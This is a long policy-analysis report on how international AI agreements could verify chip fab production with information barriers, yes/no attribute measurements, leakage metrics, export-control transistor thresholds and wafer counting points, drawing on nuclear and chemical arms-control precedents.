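# Information barriers and jointly trusted instruments for monitoring chip fabs

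## What a fab monitor has to show and what it has to hide

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. The largest AI systems run on specialised chips called accelerators, which only a handful of fabs can make. AI governance researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would cap accelerator production, or at least register each new accelerator and track it to a known data centre. Under such an agreement, one country would have to check what another country's fabs produce.

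No governments have signed an agreement of this kind. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. The reported agenda covers model testing, human control and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but not fab inspections.

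In a monitoring agreement, the host is the party whose plant is covered, and the monitoring party is the one that checks it. The host first makes a declaration of what it has or has produced, and the monitoring party then tries to find out whether the declaration is true. Nuclear safeguards already work in this order. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states must report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors then test those reports with on-site measurements, checks of the plant's layout and surveillance.

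The monitoring party needs a count of AI chips that the host cannot falsify by feeding the counter false signals, rewriting its software or sending some wafers around it. The host needs to keep its process data secret during the count, including recipes, defect densities, cycle times, tool settings, customer designs and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). These needs often conflict, because more cameras, closer sensors and direct access to the plant's records make cheating harder but also reveal more of the plant. Arms-control writers call this the transparency-security tradeoff. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) treats it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

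An information barrier is one way to resolve this conflict. It consists of the hardware, software and procedures that keep raw measurements inside an instrument and release only the results both sides agreed on beforehand. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, and whether it can work in a chip plant depends a good deal on how the plant operates.

### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 millimetres across. The fab builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. One tool lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other tools etch the pattern into the film or implant atoms through the pattern. The cycle then repeats. A leading-edge chip takes many hundreds of steps, usually spread over months. The recipe is the order of the steps and the settings at each one.

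People rarely handle wafers in a modern fab. The wafers travel in sealed carriers that hold up to 25. Vehicles on ceiling rails lower each carrier onto a tool's load port, a shelf at the front of the tool, where a robot takes the wafers out one at a time. Carriers and wafers have identifying codes, and the plant's control software logs every move. That log is the best record of production, and it is stored on the host's computers.

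A finished wafer holds a grid of identical dies, each a complete circuit. The processor die in a top accelerator is close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so only about sixty fit on a wafer. After a first electrical test, a saw cuts the wafer apart and the good dies go to a packaging plant, which may belong to another company in another country. There, machines mount them next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory chips made in separate fabs. A final test weeds out the failures and sorts the rest by speed and by how much of each chip works, and only then can finished accelerators be counted.

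Very few companies do any of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and one maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the finest layers need (the Dutch firm ASML). The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates advanced packaging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips below twenty.

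Proposals for monitoring usually present this concentration as an advantage, and it does reduce the number of inspectors needed. But it also means that a monitor in one TSMC building would be surrounded by the trade secrets of most of the AI chip industry, including those of competing firms.

### Which facts, and whose secrets

The information the monitoring party needs depends on the rule. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of what inspectors in a fab might check: that the plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or that it makes only authorised designs. Inspectors can check a cap by counting chips, but to check designs they need to know what is on the wafer, which is much closer to what customers want to hide.

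The table pairs the facts an agreement might need with the process data at risk. The pairings are inferences from how production runs, and no fab operator has confirmed them.

| Fact the agreement may need | Process data at risk in showing it | Who owns that data |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers processed in a period | Capacity, utilisation, cycle times | Fab |
| Wafers that carry accelerators, as against other chips | Product mix, customers' order volumes, launch dates | Fab and its customers |
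| Working dies per batch | Yield and defect density | Fab |
| Accelerators packaged | Sales volumes, packaging losses | Customers, packaging plant |
| HBM stacks used | Supply contracts, losses in stacking | Memory makers, customers |
| Chips that match a declared design | Circuit layout | Customers |
| Number and identity of key tools | Tool mix and expansion plans; settings and modifications if the check looks inside the tool | Fab and toolmakers |

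Counts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose one monitor reports that a fab processed 1,000 wafers of an accelerator, and another at the packaging plant reports 42,000 working dies. Anyone who knows the die's size can estimate that a wafer holds sixty, so the yield is 42,000 / (1,000 × 60), or 70%. The simplest textbook model of yield is Y = e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the density of fatal defects. For a die of 8 square centimetres, it gives D = −ln(0.70) / 8, or about 0.045 defects per square centimetre. These inputs are invented, and the real estimate would be less precise because makers sell partly defective dies with the bad blocks switched off. A competitor could still repeat the calculation every month to see how fast a new process improves. The host therefore has to consider what all the monitors' reports reveal together, which is one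 reason to have monitors report whether a quantity passes a threshold rather than the quantity itself.

The ownership column matters because a host cannot give away secrets that belong to others. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), foundries give chip designers a process design kit specific to their fab, which the designers need to put a chip into production, and in return the foundries see a good deal of the designs. So if TSMC opened its records to a monitoring party, it would expose NVIDIA's secrets too. A lithography machine also contains its maker's optics, software and service data, which the fab often has no right to show to third parties. Harack and colleagues name foundries and chip designers in their discussion of trade secrets in chip production, but toolmakers belong on the list as well, at least for any check that goes beyond reading a machine's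 nameplate.

Treaties bind states, but the secrets in a fab belong to companies, and much of the production that matters most is in Taiwan. The most important monitor in a US–Chinese agreement could well be hosted in a plant that neither government runs.

### What the proposals ask for in fabs

Scher and Thiergart give the most concrete account of what inspectors would do. Human inspectors would check that a plant has the capacity its owner claims, builds in any on-chip controls the agreement requires, and does not produce or distribute chips without authorisation. They would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Scher and Thiergart also suggest a registry of production facilities and a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and storage period as components move along the supply chain. They rate fab inspection as highly feasible within a year.

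That rating rests on generous assumptions. Scher and Thiergart suppose a level of political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. Given that, inspectors probably could be inside a fab within a year. In the entry on fabs, they don't say what the cameras may film, who watches the footage or what happens to it. Their assumptions about cheating are harsher. They assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks, and against such a state an ordinary camera, or a transfer log that the fab itself keeps, is weak evidence. They do address confidentiality in a neighbouring entry, on whether chips really contain the prescribed controls, where they propose that a small group of experts from each country evaluate the designs and a few randomly selected chips under strong information security. That amounts to managed access,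 meaning entry under rules that limit what visitors see, measure and take away, but the experts would still see the secret designs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence. Under Article VI, monitoring would start at the fabrication of both memory and logic chips and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until each chip reaches a declared data centre. The treaty's executive council could limit total annual production. Where tracking is not feasible or has not been set up, production of AI chips would stop until the treaty's technical body declared the monitoring acceptable.

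That last rule, in Article VI, would give a fab a strong commercial motive to help design a tolerable way to be monitored, because without one it would lose its AI business. By contrast, under most arms-control arrangements a host with secrets has good reason to delay work on monitoring instruments. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex they have not written, along with the definitions of an AI chip and of a production facility.

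Their commentary also raises a difficulty that the annex would have to resolve. They concede that chips are harder to monitor than missiles because a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function, yet they also write that current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. Both statements can be true, but the matrix circuits are part of the customer's layout, so a monitor that looked for them would see what the customer wants to protect. HBM is the more convenient marker because the memory stacks sit beside the processor in the package, but it becomes visible only at packaging, after the wafers have left the fab.

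The precedent cited for production monitoring is the 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years inspectors could watch the perimeter and gates of former missile plants, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they did not go inside the plant. The same arrangement would keep a fab's secrets behind the fence, but it worked for missiles because a missile needs a lorry. A wafer carrier with room for about 1,500 accelerator dies would fit in the boot of a car, so inspectors at the gate would have to search almost everything that leaves, or the counting would have to move indoors, next to the tools.

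Harack and colleagues want checks at fabrication that go beyond a count and confirm that the hardware matches its expected design, because the systems they propose for verifying AI work in data centres fail if the chips contain hidden ways round them. Inspecting finished chips would not settle this. Nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical, so an inspector who takes a sample apart cannot be certain about the rest. The checks would therefore have to happen on the production line, where they write that proposals can expect "intense pushback" from companies and their home states unless somebody develops a method of mutual verification that does not reveal secrets. They do not try to develop one, and they refer readers elsewhere for the chip supply chain as a whole.

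In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include tracking of chip production, two include production caps, and three include fab inspections, among them the proposals of Harack and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking every chip from fabrication onwards, controlling transfers and halting any fab that escapes tracking should be technically sufficient to keep new chips inside the system. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which make up nearly all of the dispute over process data. Their fallback if tracking fails is to stop production, which is verifiable, but a host would not consider it a solution.

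None of these proposals specifies what a device would sense, compute and report. Since then, no design or test of a fab monitor with an information barrier seems to have appeared. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables have no category for such a device, but they cover only proposals for AI agreements, and a prototype inside a company or a national laboratory could easily have gone unreported.

### The same conflict over warheads

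Arms controllers faced this problem decades ago. The large Cold War treaties limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which satellites can see and inspectors can measure from the outside. A warhead is a small object in a closed container, so the host could send a dummy for dismantling and keep the real one. To rule that out, an inspector has to measure the radiation that comes out of the container or passes through it. A good measurement also reveals information about the isotopes, mass and shape of the material inside. States classify that information, and the nuclear powers have undertaken not to help others build weapons.

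The solution developed in the 1990s was to have a machine take the secret measurements and show the inspector only the result. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency studied this approach in the Trilateral Initiative between 1996 and 2002, and a US–Russian instrument, the AVNG, and a joint US–UK programme took it further. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) presents a barrier made of analog electronics that distinguished an object of highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium imitation without revealing other isotopic detail. But no treaty has yet depended on any of these devices, and according to the same paper, no state has even attempted to confirm the dismantling of warheads under an arms control agreement with another party. The nuclear work therefore offers working prototypes and a lot of careful thought about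 trust, but no example of an instrument in routine use where the host has a strong motive to cheat.

Much of that thinking concerns two checks, one by each side, that come before either will rely on an instrument. In certification, the host assures itself that the instrument is safe and leaks nothing sensitive. In authentication, the monitoring party assures itself that the instrument is unaltered and reports accurately. The two checks conflict because whoever handles the instrument last has a chance to alter it, so neither side wants to give the other access after completing its own check. The host, left alone with an authenticated instrument, could change what it reports. The monitoring party could add a transmitter or a hidden memory if allowed to open a certified one.

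Certifying an instrument would involve more parties for a fab than for a warhead. The state that hosts a warhead inspection also owns the secret, and its own laboratories can decide whether to allow an instrument near the warhead. A fab operator would have to satisfy itself, its customers and probably its toolmakers, and some of those customers are rivals who would not want each other's experts examining the device. The instrument would also have to run for years on a moving line, whereas a warhead detector takes a single reading of a stationary object. However, a yield figure loses most of its commercial value within a few years, while a warhead design stays dangerous for decades, so a fab might accept a small, slow leak of information that no weapons laboratory would allow.

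## Choosing what the instrument may report

The host and the monitoring party have to agree on what a fab monitor will report before anyone designs it, because its output can reveal too much even when the electronics work perfectly. They start by writing down the claim the monitor is to check. They then list what an industry expert could infer from each possible output. The list helps them decide whether the monitor should report an exact number, a band, a yes or no, or a quarterly total. Last, they set the thresholds in the agreement, along with the number of times the monitoring party may query the monitor.

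The wording of a claim affects how much the host reveals. An inspector can confirm "this fab made no more than 40,000 accelerator dies in March" with a yes or no. Confirming "this fab made 38,400 accelerator dies in March" requires the exact number, which the host has already disclosed by declaring it. Nuclear safeguards start from exact declared quantities, so a drafter who copies their forms will ask for a figure even though checking a production cap requires only a yes or no.

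### What two honest counts give away

A 300 mm wafer has about 88 times the area of an 800 square millimetre accelerator die, but rectangles do not fit a round edge. A common approximation subtracts π × 300 / √(2 × 800), or about 24, which leaves 64 dies per wafer. If the monitors report 1,000 wafers of this product and 38,400 good dies in a month, the yield is 38,400 out of 64,000, or 60%. The Poisson yield formula used earlier then gives a defect density of D = −ln(0.60) / 8, or about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. If the next month's figures are 1,000 and 40,960, the yield is 64% and the defect density is about 0.056. A rival who saw both reports would know that the fab had cut its defect density by about an eighth in a month. Keeping the die's size secret would not help, because anyone who buys the accelerator can open it and measure the die.

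The exact figures are also less useful to the monitoring party than they seem. Suppose the true yield is 70%, and the host diverts 6,400 of its 44,800 good dies and records them as scrap. The monitors would report 1,000 wafers and 38,400 good dies. That implies a believable yield of 60%, so the inspectors would miss the diversion even though the host had disclosed a trade secret. To catch it, they would also need a count of the rejected dies and some assurance that the host destroys them.

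With that extra count, the instrument can work inside the barrier to multiply the number of wafers by 64, compare the product with the total of good and rejected dies, and report only whether the two match within a tolerance. The result is the same however that total splits between good and rejected dies, so the yield stays hidden. The table compares this balance check with the alternatives for the same invented fab.

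| Output each month, unless stated | What a rival can work out | What the host could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wafers and exact good dies | Yield of 60%, defect density, and the trend in both | Good dies booked as scrap |
| Good dies only | Sales volume; yield if the rival can estimate wafer numbers | Dies booked as scrap, and whole wafers that never reach the die counter |
| Wafers only | Use of capacity | A rise in yield: at 80%, the same wafers give 51,200 good dies, a third more |
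| Wafers to the nearest 500, good dies to the nearest 10,000 | Yield somewhere between 44% and 94% | Nearly 10,000 dies a month, besides any booked as scrap |
| Quarterly totals of wafers and good dies | Average yield for the quarter | Dies booked as scrap, and any overrun until the quarter closes |
| Good dies at or below 40,000: yes or no | That output is no higher than 40,000 | Dies booked as scrap |
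| Wafers × 64 = good + rejected dies, within 1%: yes or no | Nothing about yield | Up to 640 dies a month |

The table covers only one month, and rounding protects less over repeated reports. If monthly output varies by more than the width of a band, the average of the rounded figures settles close to the true average, and after a year or two an analyst has a fair estimate of the yield. Quarterly totals blur the monthly trend, but they disclose the average yield directly and arrive late. At the rate in the example, the fab would finish about 115,000 good dies before the first report.

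The balance check catches more than the exact counts do and reveals less, but it is the hardest to build. Several counters, possibly in different buildings, have to feed one calculation, and the inspectors have to follow rejected dies to the shredder. The check also does not enforce a cap, so an agreement would need to pair it with a yes/no answer on whether the number of good dies is within the cap. Inspectors still could not infer the yield from the two answers, as long as the cap is far from the number of good dies the fab makes.

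The number of finished accelerators may not be worth keeping secret, because the draft treaties that track every accelerator to a declared data centre would give it to the monitoring party anyway. Under such a treaty, the wafer count becomes the sensitive figure, since the monitoring party could combine it with the number of accelerators to work out the yield. The host should therefore resist reporting an exact wafer count.

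### The attribute technique

The yes/no rows in the table follow a method from warhead verification. An attribute is an agreed, non-sensitive fact that an instrument derives from a sensitive measurement. *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, a joint paper by MacArthur, Langner and colleagues from Los Alamos and the Russian weapons institute at Sarov, describes how this works. Detectors inside the barrier measure the object, and an analyser converts each result to a yes or no by comparing it with an agreed threshold. A separate component, the data barrier, lets only those yes/no signals through to a panel of green and red lights. Typical attributes are the presence of nuclear material, a mass above a threshold, or an isotope ratio below a threshold. The AVNG, which the Sarov institute built, used three attributes.

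A fab would need different attributes, such as whether accelerator wafers are below a quota, whether die area is above a limit, and whether the package contains memory stacks. Few of these call for exotic sensors. The hard part is the same, because a display too simple to leak a secret cannot prove much, and a monitor cannot tell by looking whether the host has wired a green lamp to stay on. MacArthur and colleagues admit that the lights give a monitor more confidence than a sealed box would, "but not a great deal more".

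A second operating mode is a partial remedy. When the instrument holds an unclassified test object, in a container with a distinctive notch or groove, the inspectors may open the doors and see the full spectra and count rates as well as the lights. This helps only if the measurement is the same in both modes, so the detectors must receive no signal indicating which mode is on. In a fab, a carrier of blank or obsolete wafers could serve as the test object, with every count displayed. The inspectors would then have seen the counter work, but not on the wafers they need to monitor.

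### How a yes or a no can leak

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, but the monitoring party can learn much more if it may move the threshold between questions. Suppose everyone knows that a fab makes between 0 and 102,400 dies a month. The monitoring party could ask whether output is above 51,200 and, if not, whether it is above 25,600. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to an interval 100 dies wide, which effectively discloses the production figure rather than an attribute of it. An agreement therefore has to fix the thresholds or count each change of threshold against a budget of questions.

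Fixed thresholds also leak information if the instrument is slightly noisy and the inspectors may repeat a reading. If a quantity lies 2% below the threshold and the instrument has a random error of 2%, about 16% of readings will be above the threshold. An inspector who takes a hundred readings can estimate that percentage and use it to work out how far below the threshold the true value lies, to within roughly 0.3%. The simple defence is for the instrument to measure once per batch or month, store the answer and repeat it to anybody who asks again.

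The timing of an answer can also reveal secrets. A light that shows whether a fab is processing any accelerator wafers will change colour in the month a customer's new product enters production, and launch dates are among the things customers most want to hide.

An answer that everybody expects reveals very little. If a compliant host trips an alarm in one month out of a hundred, each month's answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, and a whole year of answers carries less than one bit. So the safest attribute is one that a compliant host always passes by a wide margin, although a wide margin also gives a host room to cheat.

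### Measuring the leak

How much an answer reveals depends on what the listener already knows. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, try to put a number on it. They work at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They call the secret X and the output Y. A perfect barrier satisfies p(X|Y) = p(X), meaning that the monitoring party's beliefs about the secret are the same after the output as before. That holds only if the output has no statistical connection with the secret, which is rarely true of an output worth having. So they measure the shortfall with mutual information:

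I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]

Mutual information is the average number of bits about a barrier's input, X, that someone learns by seeing its output, Y. It depends on what the monitoring party believed about X beforehand, which the host cannot know. One proposed score for a barrier, written I*, is therefore the largest mutual information over all possible prior beliefs. This is the most the barrier could reveal on average.

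They tested the idea on a simulated inspection. A genuine item contained caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wanted to hide which of the two it was. The container could also be empty or hold one of three imitations. The detector counted gamma rays in one energy window, and the barrier showed "valid" if the count fell within n√C of C, where C is the average count for the two genuine items and √C is the normal random spread of such a count. The identity of the second isotope is at most one bit of information, and with n at about 3.75, the valid/invalid light revealed nearly 0.8 bits of it.

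A light meant to show whether an item is genuine can also reveal which isotope is inside. In simulations, a genuine item containing cobalt gives about 1,510 counts a second, and one of the imitations, which contains yttrium, gives about 1,700. If a monitoring party already suspects that the item is one of these two, it learns from a "valid" light that the isotope is cobalt.

When n was below 1, the barrier leaked very little and still gave what Reinhardt and colleagues call a reasonable amount of information about whether the item was genuine. They suggest this as a sensible setting for their example but warn that it does not generalise. Their count rates imply that a genuine item would fail the test about four times in ten, a drawback that the measurements in bits do not capture. No host would accept such frequent false accusations. An alternative barrier with a separate valid range around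 each genuine item leaked heavily at every setting.

The score would be useful in a fab negotiation because it would let the parties compare a band with a yes/no answer on the same scale and spot combinations of outputs that leak more than they expected. But the parties must first list the protected quantities and agree on a model of how each one affects the output, so the foundry, its customers and the toolmakers would have to describe their secrets in enough detail to model. The method also treats all bits alike, although one bit on whether a new process has passed 60% yield could be worth more to a competitor than twenty bits on wafer colour. Reinhardt and colleagues write that the method extends to several secrets and several outputs, but their example has one measurement, whereas a fab monitor would report for years. They also calculate the inspector's gain using the prior beliefs that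 make the leak worst, and a real inspector may hold quite different ones.

Nobody has agreed on how much leakage is acceptable, either. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in a companion paper, *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, complain that warhead verification has no standard performance measure like miles per gallon for cars. They ask what the minimum standard for leakage should be, and how much a better barrier adds to an inspector's confidence given all the other evidence. They propose that international partners define scenarios, agree on objectives and derive the measures from them. They note that nuclear safeguards already have measures like these for detection, including the quantity of material that matters, the time within which inspectors must notice a loss, and the rate of false alarms. A fab agreement could likewise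 define how many accelerators count as significant, which would also show how coarse a band can be before it stops being useful.

### Restricted outputs at enrichment and chemical plants

Instruments with limited output have monitored commercial plants for decades. Centrifuge plants enrich uranium for power stations, usually to 3–5% uranium-235, but the same machines can make weapons material. Their operators guard the centrifuge design and how the machines are connected. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned the technology agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls. The instruments that followed were meant only to detect highly enriched uranium, which is 20% uranium-235 or more.

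The continuous enrichment monitor, developed by British engineers and installed at the Capenhurst plant in England, measures the enrichment of uranium gas from outside a pipe. One detector counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits, which gives the amount of that isotope in the gas. An X-ray beam through the pipe gives the density of the gas, and so the total uranium. The ratio of the two amounts is the enrichment, but the monitor shows inspectors only whether highly enriched uranium is present and whether the equipment is working.

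The 20% threshold suits both sides because it is far above the plant's normal enrichment level. A plant that makes 4% material is very unlikely to drift over 20%, so false alarms are rare and the steady "no" reveals almost nothing about customers' orders. But the reading would also stay at "no" if the plant made 15% material, or ran undeclared uranium through the machines at ordinary enrichment. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67%, close to what the Natanz plant was making, and a yes/no test at 20% could not check that cap. The IAEA installed a newer online monitor there that measures the enrichment itself. A cap on accelerators would probably resemble the Iranian case more than the British one, since fabs with eager customers would produce right up to the limit.

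Chemical-weapons inspectors use another kind of restricted output. Their instrument separates a sample into its components, breaks the molecules of each into fragments and weighs the fragments. The pattern of fragment weights identifies the compound. A full set of patterns from a commercial plant would reveal its catalysts, impurities and intermediate products, so the analysis software can run in a restricted mode that compares each pattern with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention and displays only the matches.

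The library limits what the instrument can find. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury in 2018, and the change that added them took effect only in June 2020. A search confined to scheduled chemicals would have missed them. A fab monitor with a list of forbidden accelerator designs would have the same gap, and a chip designer can produce a variant far more easily than a chemist can invent a nerve agent. An alarm for any design not on an approved list would close the gap, but it would also flag every new phone or car chip until somebody registered it. Registration would show the monitoring party the product plans of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

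### The transistor threshold in US export law

Chip fabs already use a numerical threshold to identify accelerators, although no instrument enforces it. The threshold comes from the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry due diligence rule. The Bureau's earlier guidance told foundries to be suspicious of an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits, and that a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion and have a packaging company build it into a product with more.

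Under the 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company exporting a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. A designer approved or authorised by the US government can rebut the presumption by vouching for the chip. Otherwise, an approved packaging company, or a foundry that does the packaging itself outside China and other restricted destinations, can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

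The rule does not use an actual transistor count but multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors per square millimetre that the process can achieve. At 100 million per square millimetre, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimetres. The Bureau chose these quantities because a foundry can check them, whereas contracts may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, which would not readily reveal the chip's performance anyway. Because the formula uses the density the process allows rather than the density of the actual layout, a customer cannot get below the limit by spreading the circuits out.

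This attribute is attractive for a fab monitor because a camera could measure the area of each die in a package and detect whether memory stacks sit beside it without resolving any circuit, though the density figure would still come from the host's description of its process. But the count also flags many chips that are not accelerators. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors and is exempt only because Apple is on the approved list. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, written by a former TSMC lawyer and a researcher at the Washington think tank, notes that an exporter could lose a sale of a harmless chip because nobody reliable would attest to its performance.

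The rule's reporting requirement reveals much more than an attribute would. For chips from authorised designers, foundries must send the Bureau the product names and quantities sold each quarter, within about a month of the quarter's end. Foundries can tolerate giving these exact order volumes to a regulator that controls their licences, but giving them to a rival state would be harder to accept.

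Everything in the rule also depends on someone telling the truth. The rule was meant to stop a fraud that had already succeeded. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Bureau in August that TSMC had made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. The rule relies on the foundry or packager instead of the customer, which is an improvement as long as the foundry is honest, but under a treaty the host's foundry is the party under suspicion.

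The same letter raised doubts about the rule's legal standing. The rule depends on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau had declined to enforce since May 2025. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) considered the due diligence rule still in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) had meanwhile postponed the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from April to 31 December 2026.

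The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued on 19 November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the presumption about advanced chips, with fewer ways to rebut it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement on certain chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, and notes that Israeli designers, among others, cannot become authorised. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the reduced options for rebuttal affect chips from designers without either status, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The transistor count mattered for those chips, so US policy now depends more on who designed a chip and less on the count. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

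### When the threshold is itself a secret

One objection to attributes is that the agreed number can reveal what the measurement is meant to hide. If a warhead contains slightly more than some mass of plutonium, an attribute with its threshold at that mass reveals the design. In a fab, a host that asks for caps of 1,000 wafers and 38,400 good dies reveals its expected yield before monitoring begins. A tolerance for matching chips to a declared design would similarly hint at how much the process varies.

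The usual solution is to take the threshold from a public source. The 20 per cent enrichment threshold is a definition, so it reveals nothing about a particular plant, and a treaty's national cap on accelerators would also be public. If the number has to come from the host, it can be set far from the true value. This protects the host's information, but the host's room to cheat grows in proportion to the distance.

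The instrument could also keep the threshold secret. It could compare each item with a template, a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine, so that nobody needs to state a figure. The parties would then need a way to establish that the first item was genuine. Alternatively, the host could enter a secret threshold and publish a cryptographic commitment to it, a scrambled string that fixes the number without revealing it. A host could commit to an absurdly high threshold and pass every month, so the commitment alone proves nothing. Some commitment schemes let anyone check that several hidden numbers add up to a public total, so a country could give each fab a secret quota and prove that the quotas sum to the national cap. But only a handful of fabs can make accelerators, so this does little to keep the quotas secret. If there are two, each can work out the other's quota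 by subtracting its own from the total.

For a cap on production, a public threshold seems the better choice, even if it is a little loose. Inspectors can check the instrument against the number the treaty states, and the looseness can be made small. Suppose the die counter's monthly total has a random error of 400 and the cap is 40,000. If the parties set the alarm at 41,200, a host producing exactly at the cap will trigger a false alarm about once in 740 months. A jump to 42,400 dies will trigger the alarm almost every time. A steady overrun of 800 dies a month has only about a one-in-six chance of detection in any month, but a nearly 90% chance of triggering at least one alarm over a year.

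An agreement must also specify what happens after an alarm. With twenty monitors reporting monthly and a false alarm rate of 1%, the parties can expect two or three false alarms a year. Each one puts pressure on the host to prove its innocence by opening its records, which contain everything that reporting only an attribute was meant to hide. A monitoring party that wanted the data could welcome false alarms. The agreement should limit the number of repeat measurements, since each one gives the monitoring party another result, and state in advance what the host must show to clear itself and to whom.

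## Counting wafers and chips

A yes/no answer about a production cap depends on a count, and the parties have to decide at which stage of production to make it. Early in production, an accelerator wafer looks much like a wafer of phone processors. By final test, an accelerator is easy to recognise, but the host has had months to remove wafers and dies. A monitoring party would therefore probably want at least two counting points, one early and one late.

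### Five places to count

The entries in this table are inferences from how chip plants work. Nobody seems to have published a trial of a treaty counter at any of these places.

| Counting point | What a sensor can register | Process data it touches | How a host could get round it | What marks out an accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers at the fab gate | Closed carriers, and the wafers in each by weight | Monthly output | Use another exit, or ship blank wafers and keep the real ones | Nothing, unless someone opens the carrier |
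| Carriers at tool load ports | Each arrival, and which slots hold a wafer | Cycle times, tool use, order of steps | Load wafers by hand, or use a tool with no sensor | Nothing except the host's own records |
| Exposures in lithography | Wafers exposed, and the mask in use | Number of layers, throughput, product mix | Book extra exposures as rework, or give a mask a false code | The mask, if the host has declared it honestly |
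| Dies and memory stacks entering packaging | Number and outline of the parts | Packaging losses, package layout, memory supply | Send dies to an undeclared packaging plant | Processor dies beside high-bandwidth memory |
| Accelerators at final test | Each part that enters a test socket | Pass rates, speed grades | Remove parts before the test, or book new parts as retests | Size, memory and power draw |

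Inspectors could count wafers by weighing the closed carriers at the gate, which would reveal nothing about the circuits. A 300 mm wafer weighs roughly 128 grams, so inspectors who know the weight of the empty carrier can tell 24 wafers from 25. But blank and finished wafers weigh almost the same, as do wafers of phone chips and wafers of accelerators. To tell them apart, someone has to open the carrier and look at the grid on the wafer, which shows the size of the dies. Die size is a fair guide to NVIDIA's largest accelerators, but it would miss AMD's MI300X, which combines eight compute dies, each roughly the size of a phone processor.

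A monitor could count wafers inside the plant at the tools' load ports. Industry standards fix the shape of carriers and load ports, so one sensor design could fit tools from many makers. A light beam across an open carrier shows which slots hold a wafer. But sensors on every tool would record too much. If each carrier makes 600 stops, a fab that processes 800 carriers a month would generate 480,000 arrival records a month, and with times attached, these would show a competitor the cycle time and the order of the steps. A monitor would do better to cover only one or two kinds of tool that every advanced wafer must visit, and to store no times.

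Lithography machines are the obvious place to count wafers, since a leading-edge wafer passes through them many times. The number of exposures on a wafer doesn't identify the product, because a foundry can fill one exposure field with a single large die or several small ones. A monitor could identify products by their masks, the plates that carry the pattern, since each product has its own set and the machine reads a code on each mask. That monitor would hold a list of every customer's products, which would have to stay inside the barrier. A counter on extreme ultraviolet machines alone would miss fabs that make advanced chips with older machines and more exposures per layer, as some Chinese fabs do.

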